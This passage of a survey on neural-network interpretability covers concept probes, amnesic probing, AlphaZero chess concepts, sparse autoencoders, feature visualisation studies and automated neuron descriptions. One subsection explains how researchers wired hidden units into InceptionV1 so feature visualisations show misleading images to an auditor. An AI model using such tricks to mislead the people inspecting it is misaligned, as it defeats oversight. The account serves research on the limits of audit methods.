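Training a probe on any set of images, even a random set, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, using different random images each time. They discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of this test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random images.

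Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against an independent measure of what networks rely on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture and had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its TCAV score grew as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people also judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

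The score counts photographs regardless of the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a negligible amount gets a perfect 1.0. When the effects are close to zero, a slight change in v can flip many of them from positive to negative, and *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance in the scores.

Amnesic probing removes the property instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it relies on. For a direction w of length 1, the new activity is

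z′ = z − (z · w) w

so that z′ · w is zero. Another probe may still find the property in other directions, so they train a new one on the altered activity, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does meaningfully better than always giving the commonest answer. They then see how well BERT still predicts words. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94%. The results for BERT's final layer were as follows (all figures are percentages):

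| Property | Commonest answer | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

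A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that the model uses grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage as deleting the 738 their procedure selected.

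The result for phrases comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase starts slightly. It may also use them in earlier layers, which the test left intact.

Deleting directions can remove other information along with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the random-direction control and finds that in two out of three cases, random deletion hurt the model more than the original procedure did. This did not happen with the two more precise removal methods the paper recommends. All of these methods target information that a linear probe can read, so a network could still hold the property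 in another form.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Networks trained on human labels might represent human concepts only because people supplied those concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network.

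Their concepts were functions written in code that take a position and return a number. "Has a bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player has bishops on both colours of square and 0 otherwise. They took some functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had already written formulas for matters such as king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves. They calculated each concept's value for positions from recorded human games, usually training on 100,000 positions and testing on 30,000 others. They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

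r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The probes recovered many of the concepts. They detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once training had reached 64,000 steps. Other concepts, particularly those about pawns, were hard to recover at any stage. The probes were penalised for using many units, which may have made concepts spread over many pieces harder to recover.

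Probes began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues (2022) stress in the journal version that probes on the raw position or on the untrained network had usually done badly. The improvement must therefore come from what the network learned.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's own evaluation of a position from the values of a few concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between successive versions of the network. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, and that the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 differed mainly in their understanding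 of king safety. His assessment adds some evidence that the concepts affect AlphaZero's play, but the evidence is still correlational. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it.

In 12 cases where the probe's error was extreme, it rated White's position more highly than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. The formula therefore describes part of what AlphaZero represents, and people found a missing part by studying positions where the probe and the formula differ.

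### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

An ordinary linear probe can use every unit in a layer, including units that happen to correlate with the property in the training data. A sparse autoencoder might provide better inputs, because each direction in its dictionary is supposed to have a single meaning. A probe that combines a few of these directions should then need fewer examples and be easier to interpret.

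In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to several ordinary methods improves performance on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 dictionary directions whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plentiful data, they chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding autoencoder probes brought no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some of the training labels were wrong.

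An earlier result more favourable to autoencoder probes may have come from a weak comparison. Autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks when Kantamneni and colleagues let them use the whole text but limited ordinary probes to the last token. When ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Autoencoder probes also did worse on most of eight test sets that differed from the training data. One direction detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and it did not respond to the French phrase. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

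The evidence from image networks is more mixed. For *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested them on other kinds of picture. The table gives their accuracy in per cent for three image networks, with and without a sparse autoencoder:

| Activity used | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Photographs chosen to be hard | Paintings, cartoons etc. |
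|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with autoencoder | 83.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with autoencoder | 81.9 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with autoencoder | 78.3 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that autoencoders improve performance on unfamiliar data, but their figures support this only for DINOv2, and even then not on paintings and cartoons. The differences between networks are much larger than the effect of adding an autoencoder. The plain classifiers for CLIP and ResNet are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, yet ResNet's is barely half as accurate as CLIP's on sketches. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will perform elsewhere.

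Superposition is one possible explanation for such failures. In the earlier example, three features share two units, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A probe for the first feature, trained on cases where each feature occurs alone at strength 1, would naturally classify it as present when the first unit's activity exceeds 0.25, halfway between 1 and −0.5. If the first feature occurs at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, the activity is (0, 1.74), so the probe misses the first feature. No threshold works for every mixture. But someone who knew the three directions, and that at most two features are active, could calculate both strengths exactly.

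Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a linear method needs about 20,000 units to recover them, while a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920. A typical language model has around 4,000 units in a layer. Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but in their simulations these also failed on new combinations of features, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. A method that solves for the active features separately for each input recovered them almost perfectly when given the true directions. With learned directions, it beat a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets they tried with the language model Gemma-2-2B. In a real network, however, nobody knows the true directions, and how to find them is still an open problem.

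### What a probe leaves unspecified

Every probe starts from a property that somebody has named and labelled. McGrath and colleagues could probe AlphaZero for king safety because Stockfish's programmers had written a formula for it. If AlphaZero also relies on an idea that no player has had, nobody can label positions for it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* therefore uses a different method to search for such ideas.

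A trained probe is another learned classifier. Like the Golden Gate Bridge direction, it is no use without the network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it responds to. Its label is not a reliable guide either. Kim and colleagues trained a concept vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three it ranked highest were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. Someone who trained a probe for pedestrians would have to label the pedestrians first, and would still need to find out whether the probe responded to people or to the pavements they walk on.

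## Can pictures show what a feature detects?

When nobody has a name for what a unit or direction responds to, researchers usually start by looking at images that activate it strongly. They can search a collection of photographs for the ones with the highest activation, or synthesise an image, a method called feature visualisation.

### Synthesising an image

Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Feature visualisation looks for the image

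x\* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. A program calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of brightening or darkening each pixel on the quantity in brackets. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps and repeats the step:

x ← x + η ∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

Here η sets the size of each step. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search stops at an image that no small change would improve, although a very different image might score higher. The same procedure works for a direction d if a(x) is defined as z · d, where z is the layer's activity on x.

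The search goes wrong without the penalty. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which did much to popularise the method, reports that unpenalised searches produce images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. These patterns seem closely related to the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier label it differently.

A made-up unit shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. Its input is a row of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is

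a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 4x₄

Without a penalty, the best image is white, black, white, black, with an activation of 5. Let R(x) be the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a common penalty against noise. The stripes contain three jumps, so they score 5 − 3λ. Three white pixels followed by a black one contain one jump and score 4 − λ, which is higher once λ exceeds 0.5. When λ exceeds 4, a blank row scores highest. The same unit can therefore yield stripes, an edge or a blank row, depending on the researcher's choice of λ.

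Real penalties involve similar compromises. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Another technique shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second network trained on photographs. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second.

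Newer methods try to keep images natural without a second network. Any image can be described as a sum of waves. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the strength of each wave and lets the search adjust only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. *VITAL* (2025) aligns the synthetic image with the distribution found in real images, and reports two user studies in which people found the results easier to interpret.

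Researchers have often judged these methods by whether people can recognise something in the pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several penalties because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. But a recognisable picture may not be accurate, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties can introduce biases.

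People also choose which pictures to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain responses, including responses in a region known to respond to faces. The clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, and the paper recommends selecting representative images by eye. That is reasonable when other evidence shows that the region responds to faces. For an unfamiliar unit, choosing the most face-like picture would make the conclusion that it detects faces partly circular.

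### Photographs or synthetic images?

Photographs avoid the penalty problem, but they contain much besides the feature. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a unit's top nine photographs may all show dogs whether it responds to the eye or to the whole face. *Feature Visualization* argues that synthetic images can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, because nothing in the search favors adding a face if an eye is enough.

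A single synthetic image can mislead too. The article describes a unit in InceptionV1 whose image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better hypothesis. The photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

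Photographs can also show how a unit behaves at moderate activations, if researchers look beyond the few images that activate it most. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for describing units in words, reports that its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that images sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of simple properties such as colour fitted these images better than descriptions of complex ones.

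### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a picture conveys what a unit detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

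Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than others, and units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

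Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how units behave on natural images. This is a good answer if the goal is to specify pedestrians on real roads, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, a task that requires knowing which part of the image mattered. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs, and 60% with no reference images. So synthetic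 images had no clear advantage over the alternatives, even on the task that should suit them best.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the two-photograph test to nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. Over 1,900 people took part. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved their accuracy. Synthetic images were less useful as references for every network.

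Those scores depended on using the most extreme test images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. The strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's range, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had therefore learned largely about the very top of the unit's range from the pictures.

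### Where a feature is and what it is

The two-photograph test can also make people appear to understand more than they do. If a unit's weakly activating images all show corn, a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give little information about what it detects. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two of the 2023 networks.

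The bonus differs between networks, so it can change which one looks easier to interpret. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues found that ViT-B/32 scored 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own.

They therefore designed two tests with no wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which serve as a base for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions.

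Colin and colleagues used directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on each network's final representation, rather than single units, which may be polysemantic. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three directions that contributed most to its classification, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per network. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic image, the nine photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps marking where in those photographs it was active.

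In the localizability test, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for the average heatmap value:

- s = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m
- s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If the average value is higher than 80% of the pixel values, a click on a pixel higher than 90% of them scores 0.75, and a click on one higher than 40% scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 represents a spot of average activity. Colin and colleagues treat it as chance, but clicking at random in this example would score only 0.35 on average.

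In the semanticity test, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To measure plausibility, the researchers used CLIP to compare each description with crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions and images from unrelated features score 0.19 on this measure. The researchers measured agreement as the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

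The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives median scores for the first three measures, with localizability out of 100, and average confidence:

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
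| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood a feature.

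The plausibility scores rely on CLIP, which is itself a learned model, but ViT-B also beat the four foundation models when Colin and colleagues used six other vision-language models instead. The study can't show how much the synthetic images helped, because participants always saw them together with photographs and heatmaps.

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain the differences between networks. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability (1 means that the two rankings match perfectly). A feature that is active in one small area is easier to point to than one spread across the scene, where people have to guess what the active regions have in common.

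Networks also scored higher if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. This agreement with people had a correlation with localizability of 0.84 on one dataset of human similarity judgments and 0.71 on a second, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict interpretability.

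These correlations come from only six networks, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated activity and human-like categories may occur together. The small sample also weakens their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because six networks are too few to rule out a trade-off. None of the correlations with performance was significant, but those for classifying images and dividing them into regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

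### Pictures unrelated to a unit's behaviour

A synthetic image may show something that plays no part in how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that this is possible by building such units into InceptionV1. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. In outline, they connected these to a new unit A as follows, where k is a very large number:

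- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to change the pictures for the whole final layer, and could make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

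This kind of deception requires control over the network, so it matters most when a company gives a model to an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated images for its output units, such as the one for "cat", and compared the activity these images caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the activity from synthetic cat images resembled the activity from cat photographs about as little as it resembled the activity from photographs of other things. The similarity rose only in the last third.

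They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for the early and middle layers of this network. But they tested only one visualisation method on one unaltered network, and an image that the network processes differently across its layers could still show something that matters at the end of the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result. They assume that the search finds the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both activation values. Someone who always guesses that a new image's activation is halfway between those values can be wrong by at most half the range. They prove that no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network, or even guarantee telling whether the new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

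Suppose, for example, that two units respond to a single pixel with brightness from 0 to 1. Both output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, but the first switches on at a brightness of 0.1 and the second at 0.9. The units have the same highest and lowest images, but their outputs differ at every brightness between 0.1 and 0.9. If we knew that the output rose in a straight line, the two extremes would tell us the output at every brightness. With more pixels, even knowing that the output was linear would not be enough, because the extreme images show which pixels raise or lower the activation, but not by how much.

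The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out useful predictions about the units that training produces. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a unit might detect, but not to confirm it.

### From a picture to a specification

These experiments test whether people can recognise what activates a unit, which is easier than stating it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many ordinary categories. But participants can choose correctly without being able to explain how. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not tell how the participants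 had done it. In such cases, the pictures may have passed on some of the network's ability without making it explicit.

Pictures can still suggest a specification. If a unit's top photographs and synthetic images all show red octagons, "red octagon" is a sensible hypothesis about the typical case. But these pictures represent only the unit's strongest responses, so they do not show whether an orange octagon or a half-hidden one also counts. There may also be no natural cut-off at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the number of images tapers off smoothly as activation rises, with no separate group at the top, so somebody has to choose the threshold. To find out what falls on each side of it, researchers need to measure the unit's response while changing one property at a time, such as the octagon's colour from red to orange.

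## Can a feature be described in words that can be tested?

A picture can suggest that a unit detects red octagons, but testing this requires a way to tell which images contain red octagons without relying on the network. The simplest way is to use images that people have already labelled and measure how closely the unit's activations match the labels. Other methods produce descriptions ranging from logical formulas to whole sentences, which can express more than a label but are harder to check.

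### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection of images in which most pixels have several labels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". They used these images to study convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its activity forms a map.

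For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image and treat every pixel above the threshold as active. Let M be the set of active pixels and L the set of pixels with a given label, both taken over all the images. The match between them is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

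Intersection over union is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Like precision and recall, it doesn't count items that are in neither set. For the rule about red octagons in the earlier stop-sign example, it would be 80 / (80 + 10 + 20), or 0.73.

Bau and colleagues give each unit the label with the highest IoU and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is low, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their area. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold makes each unit active on so few pixels. If sky covered 5% of all pixels, a unit that was active only on sky could not score above 0.1. Even so, a label that passes this test falls far short of a specification.

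They also asked people whether each label described most of the patches that activated a unit strongly. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, people accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. One reason is that the collection has few words for simple shapes and textures. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit will score badly if the collection has no label for what it detects, even if people can easily understand it.

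In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, so a network using them could classify images equally well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. How accurately a network classifies images therefore doesn't determine how many of its units match a word.

### Combining labels into formulas

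Many units match no single label well. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore search for logical combinations of labels, such as

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

which they found for a unit in ResNet-18, here trained to recognise scenes. The search starts with 1,105 single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It joins each of these to further concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

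The formulas can correct labels that are too narrow. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17 and covers pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but not football fields. Across the layer's 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, but the average formula still matches its unit poorly. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because allowing longer formulas can only improve the best match on the images searched.

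Mu and Andreas examined 128 of the units by hand and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In some of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images showed that it detected vertical rails, for which the collection has no label. A computer could check the formula exactly, but a person had to look at the images to find the better description.

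Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some units responded when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushed the network towards "contradiction". This network tended to be less accurate on examples that activated units with a higher IoU (a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.31 in the image network). Mu and Andreas suggest that a rule simple enough for their formulas to capture is usually too simple for judging whether sentences contradict each other.

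The usual search can miss good formulas because it discards concepts that match poorly alone but would match well in combination. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that when labels overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available. Even the best formula may still be a poor description, because the guarantee is only that no other allowed formula matches better.

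Another limitation is that the formulas usually describe only a unit's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each. This can separate what activates a unit strongly from what activates it moderately.

The methods also need images with labelled regions and focus on convolutional units, both of which *CoSy* (2024) lists as limitations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses another model to label the images, so users can add a missing concept such as "vertical rails". But users have to trust that model to recognise vertical rails, much as engineers using Con_spec had to trust CLIP to recognise wheels.

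### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can write a description without a fixed list of concepts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe units in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the unit's activity marked on each token, and proposes a phrase such as "days of the week". Using only that phrase, it then predicts the unit's activity on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

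OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 units. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions also scored worse than those written by people. OpenAI notes that a high score shows only a correlation, which may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of text.

Even a high score is not strong evidence for a description, because of how researchers choose the passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001", which is wrong for half of the cases it covers. The score uses the five passages that activate the unit most strongly and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", as the description predicts, so the error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one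 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Descriptions can also be too narrow. If a unit responds strongly to "Monday" and moderately to the other days, the passages that activate it most may all contain "Monday", and nothing in them would suggest that the unit also responds to other days.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested directly whether descriptions were too broad or too narrow. They randomly chose 300 units from about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To find descriptions that were too broad, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each one, put each word or phrase into a sentence, and checked whether the unit responded. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they collected text that activated the unit and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered it. They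 checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

Precision was 0.64, so the units did not respond to about a third of what their descriptions covered. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of what activated the units. One unit described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday.

The recall figure may be somewhat too low, because it counts any activity above zero, and very weak activity may not mean much. A stricter threshold might raise recall, but it could only lower precision, because the units would then respond to even fewer of the sentences that fit their descriptions. The original scores also didn't help identify the better descriptions. Among these 300, the correlation between the original score and a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. But all 300 had high scores to begin with, so this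 doesn't show that the score is useless across the full range.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the units affected the output as their descriptions suggested. Suppose a model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and a certain unit holds the year. Replacing the unit's activity with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping many units at once. On most tasks, choosing units by their GPT-4 descriptions and scores worked no better than choosing them at random, and it had a modest advantage only for numbers.

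Units chosen by directly measuring how well their activity tracked the relevant words had much stronger effects. In the first layer, the best 20% of units, still hundreds of them, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single unit changed the answer as predicted. Single units may be the wrong things to describe, so the descriptions are not the only problem.

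Even an accurate phrase may be too vague to test. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover Italian food, pizza toppings, or both. Somebody has to decide which of these it covers before running the test, and the decision affects the score. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, which probably made the descriptions look more precise than they are. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because its statements have fixed meanings. That would settle what a description covers, although a program for "pizza" would have the same difficulties as one for "pedestrian".

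A description also has to suit the data people apply it to. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find differences between groups of texts, such as answers to open-ended survey questions. Carlson reports that ready-made descriptions of features are usually poor for data unlike the autoencoder's training data. In his method, a language model writes new descriptions from some of the texts under study, and a classification task tests them on held-out texts. This measures how well each description works on a particular kind of text, which is more useful than a single score for all purposes.

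### The Golden Gate Bridge and the coffins

Directions from a sparse autoencoder may be easier to describe than single units. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues tested its description in several ways.

Researchers first tested the description "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" against text on which the direction was active. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the description fitted the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for text that the description identified cleanly, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. The strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The description is therefore accurate only above some level of activity.

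Testing whether the direction responds to every mention of the bridge was harder because, as Templeton and colleagues explain, it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. For every sentence, the direction had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary. It did better than the "living room" direction, which did not respond to the French phrase, but a few sentences that name the bridge are not enough to estimate recall.

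They then fixed the direction's activity at ten times its usual maximum to test its effect on the output, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This effect fits the description well, and Huang and colleagues could not find such evidence for single units. But ordinary text never produces such high activity, so the experiment reveals less about what the direction does under normal conditions.

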